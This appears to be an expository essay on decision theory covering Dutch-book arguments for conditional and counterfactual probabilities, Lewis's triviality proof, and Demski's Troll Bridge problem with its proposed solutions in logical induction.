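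One of Zhang's examples uses two urns, one with eight red balls and two blue, the other with two red and eight blue. A fair coin decides which urn a ball comes from, and every ball in one of the urns is spotted. If the spotted balls are in the mostly red urn, the probability that a red ball is spotted is 4/5, but calculating that probability within each urn and averaging the two results gives 1/2. Bets could also be settled by the standard in Leitgeb (2012), which holds that a counterfactual is true when the conditional chance is very high. The bet would then pay $1 on every good machine if 0.9 counts as very high, and would never pay if it does not.

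A bet on a compound sentence can have more than two defensible prices. Zhang asks how probable it is that a fair die lands on 2 if it lands on a prime, or on 1 if it does not. She finds arguments in the literature for 1/3, 5/9 and 1. If the bet pays $1 on a 1 or a 2 and nothing otherwise, its fair price is a third of a dollar. If it also pays a third of a dollar on the other four numbers, the fair price rises to 5/9 of a dollar. If it pays $1 whatever happens, the fair price is $1.

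Even ordinary Dutch-book arguments assume a rule for settling bets. Suppose a bet pays only if the available information establishes the claim. A person can then give probability 0 to a claim, 0 to its negation, and 1 to "one or the other" without facing a sure loss, because the information may establish neither. Under the usual rule, a bet pays exactly when the claim is true, and the same probabilities guarantee a loss.

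Zhang's result undermines the claim that coherence determines one correct probability for a conditional. Coherence determines one price for each contract, but the word "if" does not specify which contract is being priced. The player can therefore consistently charge 18 cents for one bet and 50 cents for the other. A Dutch book that assumed refunds at the original price would not show that 50 cents is the wrong price for a bet with refunds by type.

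The result does not show that 0.5 is the right probability for the counterfactual either. The contract pays 90 cents on an unpressed good machine because its writer had already decided to hold the machine's type fixed. *Some theses about the chances of counterfactuals* (Dorr 2024) gives an example where this choice makes a large difference. Jones is trapped at the top of a burning building and will soon have to jump or risk the stairs. He is extremely unlikely to jump without a net, and the fire engine that could bring one is stuck in traffic. Given that he jumps, a net is probably there and he probably survives. But with the presence or absence of a net held fixed, he would probably die if he jumped. A contract can be written using either figure, so its fair price does not show which one is the probability of the counterfactual.

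### One contract with two prices

The CDT agent in the two-stage book cannot use Zhang's result as a defense, because Demski's bookie buys back the same contract that she sold. At the machine, her contract would pay the player $50 minus the machine's payout if he presses, and nothing if he walks away. It is worth

0.5 × (0.82 × $50 − 0.18 × $50) = $16

before the decision. During the decision, the player values it at 0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $50 = $0 if he presses, and it is void if he doesn't. The terms of settlement never change, so they cannot explain the change of price.

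A better defense is that a called-off bet can change in value when the bettor gains control of its condition. Fusco imagines two coins that either both have a 0.9 chance of heads or both have a 0.1 chance, with each possibility equally likely. Consider a $1 bet that coin B lands heads, called off unless coin A is heads. If someone flips coin A, heads is evidence that both coins favor heads, so the bet is worth 82 cents. But if a person holding coin A places it heads up, that is no evidence about the bias, and the bet is worth 50 cents. She can sell the bet for 60 cents, place the coin and expect to gain 10 cents. Fusco links the evidential formula to flipping the coin and the causal formula to placing it.

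A causal decision theorist can say that choosing an act is like placing the coin. Before the decision, the act is an event to predict, and during the decision it is under the agent's control, so the fair price of a called-off bet on it may change. Placing a coin by hand breaks the connection between its position and its bias, so an EDT agent would also value the bet at 50 cents. The comparison fits the player's choice less well, because his presses remain connected to the type of machine even when he chooses them. To get 0.5, he has to reason as if his choice broke the connection, although he expects it will not. Causal decision theorists think deliberation requires this and evidential decision theorists deny it, so the coin example illustrates their disagreement but does not resolve it.

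### Conditionals as propositions

The problem of settlement would disappear if a conditional stated a proposition whose probability always equaled the conditional probability. A bet on the conditional would then have the same fair price as a called-off bet. Robert Stalnaker proposed this for indicative conditionals. Writing A → B for "if A, then B", Stalnaker's thesis is that

P(A → B) = P(B | A)

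for every rational probability function P with P(A) > 0.

In 1976 Lewis proved that the thesis holds only in trivial cases. Suppose that "A and B" and "A and not B" both have positive probability. The laws of probability require that

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) · P(B) + P(A → B | not B) · P(not B).

Now apply Stalnaker's thesis to the beliefs of someone who has learned B. For that person, the probability of A → B must equal P(B | A and B), which is 1. For someone who has learned that B is false, it must equal P(B | A and not B), which is 0. Putting these values into the equation gives

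P(A → B) = 1 · P(B) + 0 · P(not B) = P(B).

The thesis also makes P(A → B) equal to P(B | A), so P(B | A) = P(B). This means A can never be evidence for or against B. At the machine, the probability of a payout is 0.09, and the probability of a payout given a press is 0.18. Stalnaker's thesis would require them to be equal.

The disputed step applies the thesis after a person learns B and after they learn that B is false. This assumes that a rational person could hold each of those sets of beliefs, and that A → B states the same proposition throughout. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, defends the first assumption against several objections. One is that a person's total evidence is always too specific for anyone to learn just B or just its negation. Lewis answers with a proof that uses any finite set of mutually exclusive pieces of possible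 evidence. He gives another proof for people whose evidence makes them more confident but not certain. But he grants that his arguments do not affect a conditional whose meaning varies with the beliefs of the person using it.

Schultheis accepts this kind of variation and supports it with Allan Gibbard's story of a poker game on a riverboat. Zack has seen the hand of Pete's opponent and signaled it to Pete, so he writes, "If Pete called, he won." Jack has seen both hands and knows that Pete's is lower, so he writes, "If Pete called, he lost." Each is right given what he knows, which makes sense if their conditionals state different propositions. Someone who learns B would then use A → B to state a different proposition than before, so Lewis could not substitute the 1 and the 0 into his equation. Bas van Fraassen and Andrew Bacon have shown that versions of Stalnaker's thesis restricted in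 roughly this way are consistent.

Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that Lewis's proof relies on an implausibly strong idea of what makes something a rational requirement. Edgington (2008) describes a conditional belief as belief in one thing under the supposition of another, rather than belief that something is the case, and asks whether the same is true of counterfactuals. If so, the counterfactual need not be true or false when the player walks away, and a called-off bet is a natural way to measure his opinion.

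Skyrms's thesis has a similar triviality problem, so triviality does not favor 0.18 over 0.5. Schultheis proves this by supposing that a person learns whether the counterfactual is true. If the player became certain that the machine would pay, Skyrms's thesis would require him to be certain that its chance of paying was 1. If he became certain that the counterfactual was false, he would have to be certain that the chance was not 1. His present probability for the counterfactual must therefore equal his probability that the chance is 1, which is zero because the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1. But Skyrms's formula gives 0.5. Schultheis responds by letting counterfactuals vary with context too. Schwarz argues that other triviality proofs about counterfactuals fail, often because they apply claims about chance to people who already know too much about the outcome.

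Demski's equation avoids these results because it is weaker, covering only expected utilities at the time of the decision. The bookie could extend it to probabilities by writing her contract on an event, such as a payout. Even then, P(payout | do(press)) could be a number that the player uses to evaluate pressing, without being his probability for any proposition. Lewis's proof requires a proposition that keeps its meaning as the player learns more, and the two-stage book doesn't supply one.

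Even when the two figures match before a choice, they may not determine what the player should think afterwards. Suppose that he is equally likely to press good and bad machines, so that both figures are 0.5. He walks away without pressing, then opens the machine and finds that it was good. He now thinks that it would have paid with probability 0.9 if he had pressed. His probability of having pressed is zero, so there is no conditional probability for this figure to match, and Demski's bookie has no bet to sell him.

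## Equal values without identity: the Troll Bridge problem

Demski accepts his own Dutch book but does not conclude that counterfactuals are conditionals. Avoiding the Dutch book requires cdt(a) to equal edt(a) for any act the agent might perform. The simplest way to ensure this is to define cdt(a) as edt(a), so that the agent works out what would happen if it performed an act by conditioning on that act. In the discussion of his 2020 argument, Demski said he was tempted to build the equality into an agent's starting beliefs, but worried that this would expose the agent to a problem called Troll Bridge. His April 2021 essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, treats that problem as a reason to keep the two quantities separate but make them agree.

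### Three views of counterfactuals

The essay sets out two views that Demski rejects and one that he favors. The most liberal, which he calls Permissive CDT, holds that almost any counterfactual beliefs can be rational. He compares it to probability theory, whose founders made progress by asking which beliefs are coherent and leaving aside which are correct. Its one fixed rule is that if an agent believes A would happen if it did B, and it does B, then A must happen. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an act by performing the act. Any further rules must be weak enough to allow two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The agent never explores at random, because an agent that tried everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. It experiments only when it expects the information to be worth what it gives up.

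Sam Eisenstat, who produced most of the results on Troll Bridge, favored something like this view until Demski persuaded him otherwise with a Dutch book. Demski rejects the view because it allows CDT and EDT to differ.

At the other extreme, an agent following the inferential theory predicts an act's consequences by adding "I perform this act" to what it knows and seeing what follows. A probabilistic agent conditions on the act, and a proof-based agent adopts it as an extra axiom. Demski considers this the core intuition behind EDT. The theory leaves no gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations for a bookie to exploit, but he thinks it is probably wrong because agents that follow it fail Troll Bridge.

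Demski's own proposal, restrictive counterfactual decision theory (RCDT), keeps the counterfactual value separate from the conditional one. The two should match in real situations but may differ in situations the agent merely supposes.

### The bridge and the proof

In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski presents Eisenstat's results about an agent that wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which here means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can instead take a worse route through the stream.

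| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and its logic is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent does not cross | 0 |

The agent reasons in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is inconsistent if it proves both a claim and its negation, in which case it proves every claim. Most people who have considered it think PA is consistent. But the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

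The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I perform this act, I get this utility" and performs the act with the highest utility it can prove. If it finds no such proof, it does not cross. This is a version of the inferential theory, because the agent gets the value of an act from a conditional.

Demski's argument uses Löb's theorem. You might expect PA to prove, for every claim X, that if X has a proof then X is true. Löb showed that PA can prove this only for claims that it can prove anyway:

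if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves X if it proves the statement "if PA proves X, then X is true." When X is 0 = 1, this statement is equivalent to saying that PA is consistent. If PA proved it, PA would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem can also be used to prove statements about an agent that acts on proofs. Because a proof of X can change what the agent does, PA may be able to show that a proof of X would make X true, which is enough for PA to prove X.

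Now let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Demski's post applied Löb's theorem inside an assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. Changing the order of the assumptions avoids the problem.

1. Suppose that PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can prove that staying off the bridge gives 0, so it must have found a proof that crossing gives +10 or 0.
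3. PA has now proved that crossing gives two different utilities. It follows that PA proves the agent does not cross.
4. In logic, a conditional counts as true if its "if" clause is false. So PA also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10". The agent crosses whenever PA proves this, and PA can check that from the agent's code, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

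So if PA proves X, then crossing does lead to −10, which means X is true. This argument can be formalized in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and the agent does not cross the bridge.

The agent's refusal to cross is understandable, since it acts only on what it can prove and cannot prove that its logic is consistent. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it should be unsure. One commenter defended the agent's reasoning by arguing that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That proof would also establish the agent's consistency, the commenter said, and only an inconsistent agent can prove its own consistency. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously wrong for an agent that needs a proof before it acts, but he thought the mistake was much clearer in an agent that can take risks.

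### An agent that refuses at any odds

The probabilistic version uses an EDT agent that gives probability zero to anything it can refute. To keep its conditional expectations defined, the agent follows a form of the chicken rule and immediately performs any act it gives probability zero. Otherwise it chooses the act with the highest conditional expectation, and it stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

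Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it would cross for that reason. Weighing the risk in the ordinary way, it would value crossing at

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8,

and would cross. But suppose that PA proves crossing leads to −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is then −10, which is worse than the 0 it gets by staying. If it crosses anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent does get −10. A proof of the claim would again make it true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent's 99% confidence no longer matters, because edt(cross) is now −10.

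The size of the danger makes no difference either. If the agent lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion and still gained 10 from a safe crossing, it would refuse for the same reason. Making the agent cross when there is a tie doesn't help, since the troll can count that as another dumb reason. The agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, not know every logical truth, and this proof is short.

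An agent that has crossed safely many times has evidence that the bridge is safe, but it may still stop crossing. Demski considers an agent that uses logical induction and explores at random, with a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Such an agent might cross for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every crossing, and then stop when it finds the proof.

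Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An EDT agent avoids smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, and the agent in Troll Bridge avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign that something is wrong with its reasoning. Demski illustrates the mistake with a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she rejects the winning move. In discussion, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be a reason to expect more bad moves, but he still thought it circular to call a move dumb only because of the mistakes that would follow if it were dumb.

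An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, contains the same idea without the troll. The risky act gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the safe act gives 5. PA proves that the risky act gives 0. The post attributes this result to a "causally backwards" step in the proof, which goes from the act to the successful proof search that must have caused it. In a causal model, one would delete the arrow from the search to the act before working out the act's effects. The post notes that logic has no good equivalent of this operation.

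### A separate value blocks the proof

Demski gives a simple example of an agent that escapes. It has separate counterfactual values of +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and chooses by them. Suppose again that PA proves crossing leads to −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual value can stay at +10. The agent then crosses because crossing has the higher value. Since this is a good reason, the troll leaves the bridge alone.

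| | Agent that chooses by conditional expectations | Agent with separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of crossing, supposing PA proves it leads to −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Why the agent would cross under that supposition | Only for a dumb reason | Crossing looks best |
| Does the supposed proof make its conclusion true? | Yes | No |
| Does PA prove that crossing leads to −10? | Yes | No |
| Conditional expectation for crossing in reality | −10 | +10 |

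The last row is the important one for the Dutch book. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would no longer make that claim true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The agent can then expect +10 given that it crosses, so its conditional and counterfactual expectations agree. (With a 1% doubt about PA's consistency in the original version, both could be 9.8.) The two values differ only under a supposition that never comes true. Demski's bookie cannot profit from that difference because she trades at the agent's actual prices.

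A Permissive CDT agent can escape Troll Bridge in the same way, because Permissive CDT also lets counterfactual values differ from what the agent has proved. But it does not require the values to agree in reality. The inferential theory makes them agree in every case, real or supposed, which allows the proof to succeed. Demski's bookie needed only two numbers to be equal just before a choice.

This solution requires giving up a rule that many people would expect counterfactuals to obey: if an act provably leads to a result, then the result would follow if the agent performed the act. A commenter objected that an agent that broke this rule would be ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski replied that he was giving up the rule deliberately, and that the agent would never actually see such a proof about crossing.

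### A troll that punishes the difference

Suppose the troll changes what counts as a dumb reason, and now blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing differ. If PA proved that crossing leads to −10, the agent with separate values would have a conditional expectation of −10 and a counterfactual expectation of +10. It would cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The proof would once again make its conclusion true, so PA does prove that crossing leads to −10, and this time the agent actually crosses and gets −10.

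Demski replies that this troll punishes anyone who does not decide as EDT recommends. Since an EDT agent doesn't cross, nobody else should either, and there is clearly no dilemma. He proposes two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and it must seem that the agent could cross safely. The new troll fails the second test. So does a troll that blows up the bridge under anyone without a record of safe crossings, because nobody can build up such a record. The bridge would always explode, so an agent does nothing wrong by refusing to cross.

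In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, the commenter who complained about ignored evidence also appealed to Demski's own standard that counterfactuals should line up with reality. The commenter argued that an agent that crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad seems to have a bad reason by its own standards. Demski answered that this begs the question by treating whatever is provable as real. By lining up with reality, he meant that when the agent performs an act, it should see the result its counterfactuals predicted, and an agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely has good evidence for expecting +10. The commenter agreed that the attempted proof contained an error but still found the approach worrying. Demski said that if such a proof succeeded against his theory, he would accept that crossing blows up the bridge and would not cross.

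Supporters of the inferential theory can make a similar complaint about the original problem. Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based agents think that it makes perfect sense for the agent to reason as if its act controlled whether PA is consistent, and that the troll is unfair to such agents. But this complaint is weaker. Under the original troll, an agent that simply crosses gets +10 if PA is consistent, whereas an agent that respects logic cannot get across when the troll punishes the difference. The original problem therefore shows a drawback of deriving values from conditionals, while the new one mostly shows that a troll can make any bridge impassable.

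The commenter who had challenged Demski's standard also suggested that the agent could avoid the trouble by thinking less. It could notice that a line of reasoning was dangerous and stop, or return to its earlier beliefs and explore a different line. Demski doubted that this would work, because the proof is so short that the agent would have to stop before it had thought long enough for any of its beliefs to be reliable.

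### Why experience may not close the gap

Demski's example shows that equal but separate values are possible, although it simply gives the agent the +10. A full theory would have to explain how an agent's counterfactual values come to match its conditional ones. Demski uses a repeated version of Newcomb's problem to test whether an agent could learn this match from experience. The transparent box always contains $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would one-box, and nothing otherwise.

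Let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing in a given round. Under the causal hypothesis, the choice makes no difference to the prediction, so one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p. Under the rival hypothesis, the prediction would match whatever the agent did, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1.

| Probability of one-boxing | Causal value of one-boxing | Causal value of two-boxing | Rival value of one-boxing | Rival value of two-boxing |
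|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.10 | $1.10 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.99 | $9.90 | $10.90 | $10 | $1 |

An agent that is nearly certain what it will do can learn little from doing it, because the hypotheses predict almost the same payoff for that act. An agent that is 99% sure it will two-box expects $1.10 or $1 from two-boxing, depending on the hypothesis. The hypotheses predict very different payoffs for one-boxing, but the agent rarely one-boxes.

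At p = 0.5, they differ by $5 on each act. An agent that mostly believes the causal hypothesis might be this uncertain about what it will do if the value of experimenting roughly made up for the $1 it expects to lose by one-boxing. Whichever act it performs, the rival hypothesis correctly predicts the payoff, so it seems the agent should become less confident in the causal hypothesis.

Whether it does depends on how the bets work. In logical induction, a reasoner's beliefs are like market prices, and traders who bet successfully gain influence over them. Suppose the causal hypothesis sets the prices. A trader who believes the rival hypothesis buys a contract for $5 that pays whatever one-boxing would earn, and sells a contract for $6 that pays whatever two-boxing would earn.

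If the agent one-boxes, it finds $10 and the trader gains $5 on the first contract. But the agent now knows that the opaque box was full. Under the causal hypothesis, it would have earned $11 by two-boxing, so the price of the other contract rises from $6 to $11 and the trader is down $5 on it. The agent can't go back and two-box in that round, so nothing will bring the price down.

| What the agent does | Contract on one-boxing | Contract on two-boxing | Total if both contracts stay open | Total if the bet on the untaken act is refunded |
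|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | +$5 (bought at $5, pays $10) | −$5 (sold at $6, now priced at $11) | $0 | +$5 |
| Two-boxes | −$5 (bought at $5, now priced at $0) | +$5 (sold at $6, pays $1) | $0 | +$5 |

The same holds for every value of p. Before the choice, the contract on two-boxing is priced at 1 + 10p dollars. Afterwards its price is $11 with probability p and $1 with probability 1 − p, which also averages 1 + 10p dollars. The causal hypothesis therefore predicts its own price changes correctly on average, so the trader cannot profit from them. Demski suspected that a trader who backed the rival hypothesis might even lose money, and he listed the question as still needing to be checked.

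Refunds change the result. If the trader gets a refund on whichever act the agent does not perform, only the contract that the agent's experience can settle counts. The trader then earns an average of

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

dollars per round, or $5 when p is 0.5. This is also the most that Demski's bookie could take in each round, at full stakes, by selling the agent bets on both acts and buying them back. Both profits come from the gap between the causal values and the conditional expectations of $10 and $1. As the trader grows richer, the agent's counterfactual values should move toward the conditional ones.

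A two-boxer will say that the agent has no error for experience to correct. If the opaque box was full, two-boxing would have earned $11, and the agent is right to keep believing this. Eisenstat once offered a different defense. Under the causal hypothesis, the agent one-boxes only as an experiment, so it may suspect that the predictor rewards experiments with $10 but would not reward one-boxing for its own sake, and no experiment could rule this out.

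Demski grants that an agent can learn nothing if that suspicion is true, but he does not think this justifies a way of learning that favors the causal hypothesis forever. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 should be able to find out which is better by trying both, and he worries that open bets on untaken acts could prevent even that. The example shows that an agent with Permissive CDT's loose rules might never reach the equality that the Dutch-book argument requires, though it does not refute two-boxing.

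### What a complete theory would need

RCDT needs constraints that make counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other as the agent learns, at least where it gets good feedback. They must not force the two to be equal at all times, because the agent would then fail Troll Bridge. A temporary gap would still let the bookie make some profit, but this is acceptable by the standard of logical induction if her total winnings are limited. As of 2021, Demski had not constructed a theory that met these conditions, but he had suggested two ways to look for one.

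One option is to add rules to Permissive CDT. The rules would have to favor the rival hypothesis in the repeated Newcomb's problem but still let the agent cross the bridge. They couldn't include the obvious rule that an act would have whatever outcome it provably leads to, because a proof that crossing is bad could then stop the agent again.

The other is to replace counterfactual bets with something closer to called-off bets, so that experience can correct them. Ordinary called-off bets won't do. Their price is a ratio, which for a bet on a safe crossing is

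P(the agent crosses and gets +10) / P(the agent crosses).

A proof that crossing leads to −10 makes the numerator of this fraction zero, so the price falls to zero and the agent refuses to cross. Demski wants a contract that pays and refunds like a called-off bet, but whose price does not automatically respond to such a proof. He considers this proposal a radical departure, because philosophers who reject the ratio as a definition of conditional probability usually still accept that the two are equal wherever P(B) is above zero. He and two colleagues thought somebody might already have worked out something similar for logical induction, but they could not quickly reconstruct it.

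As the cricket match showed, a bookie can make a sure profit from an agent whose price for a called-off bet differs from the ratio. So under this proposal, the new price would also have to match the ratio in real situations and differ from it only under suppositions. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, since it learns nothing from refunds about an act it never performs. Demski thinks it could cross the bridge anyway, because it might do so on the basis of its contract prices rather than because of the rule.

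Learning also depends on the environment. Demski expects any proof of convergence to require that experiments do no lasting harm and that the agent gets enough information about its payoffs. He suggests that a human supervisor could give an AI system feedback about acts it did not take, which the system could not get by acting alone. This feedback would settle bets that otherwise stay open forever, but only according to the supervisor's view of what would have happened. A supervisor who accepted the causal hypothesis would tell a one-boxer that taking both boxes would have earned it $11.

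### Attempts at a solution

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a post that predates Demski's essay, loosens the connection between proof and belief instead of separating the two values. A safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying put 0.5, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses through exploration. In ordinary logical induction, a trader can bet without limit on a claim once there is a proof of it, because the bet cannot lose. If there were a proof that crossing is bad, bets on that claim would therefore outweigh all others and make the agent refuse to cross, which is the step needed to apply Löb's theorem.

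The post limits the size of each trader's bets and adds a wealthy "enforcer" that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. This keeps the value of crossing above 0.505, so the agent would cross even if it found a proof that crossing was bad. Assuming that such a proof exists therefore no longer makes its conclusion true. Traders who bet against the enforcer sell it shares for about 51 cents each, and those shares pay $1 except when the agent explores, so these traders should lose money in the long run. The post does not fully prove that the enforcer can never go broke, and it describes the solution as "horribly hacky".

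The method gets the agent across the bridge, but it makes the agent's beliefs worse. The limit on bets also exposes the agent to some fast-growing bets on claims it has already proved, because its beliefs catch up with the proofs too slowly. Demski has a related objection. Tightening the connection between proof and belief normally helps, because it stops others from making a guaranteed profit from the agent, and he sees no independent principle for loosening it in this one case.

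In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a reader claimed to have a theory of logical counterfactuals that keeps conditionals consistent with counterfactuals, and under which an agent crosses the bridge and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The reader said the theory was not fully formalized and had no account of learning. It therefore left out the hardest part, explaining how the two values come to agree, which was Demski's main aim. Another reader asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics.

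The question was still under discussion in 2026. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* posted an AI-generated survey of researchers' views. The survey listed counterfactuals among the unsolved problems and quoted Demski's 2021 admission that he had not constructed a solution. This is weak evidence about the state of the field, since the quotation was nearly five years old.

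Another comment there mentioned MUPI, a framework that avoids counterfactuals about logic. A MUPI agent is uncertain which universe it is in and which policy it is running. When it considers an act, it updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it performs that act, which shifts probability toward universes where similar agents behave similarly. This is close to the inferential theory. It gives the agent a well-defined way to treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents, but if the agent's beliefs also had to respect every proof it found, it would need some other way to block the argument that keeps an EDT agent from crossing the bridge.
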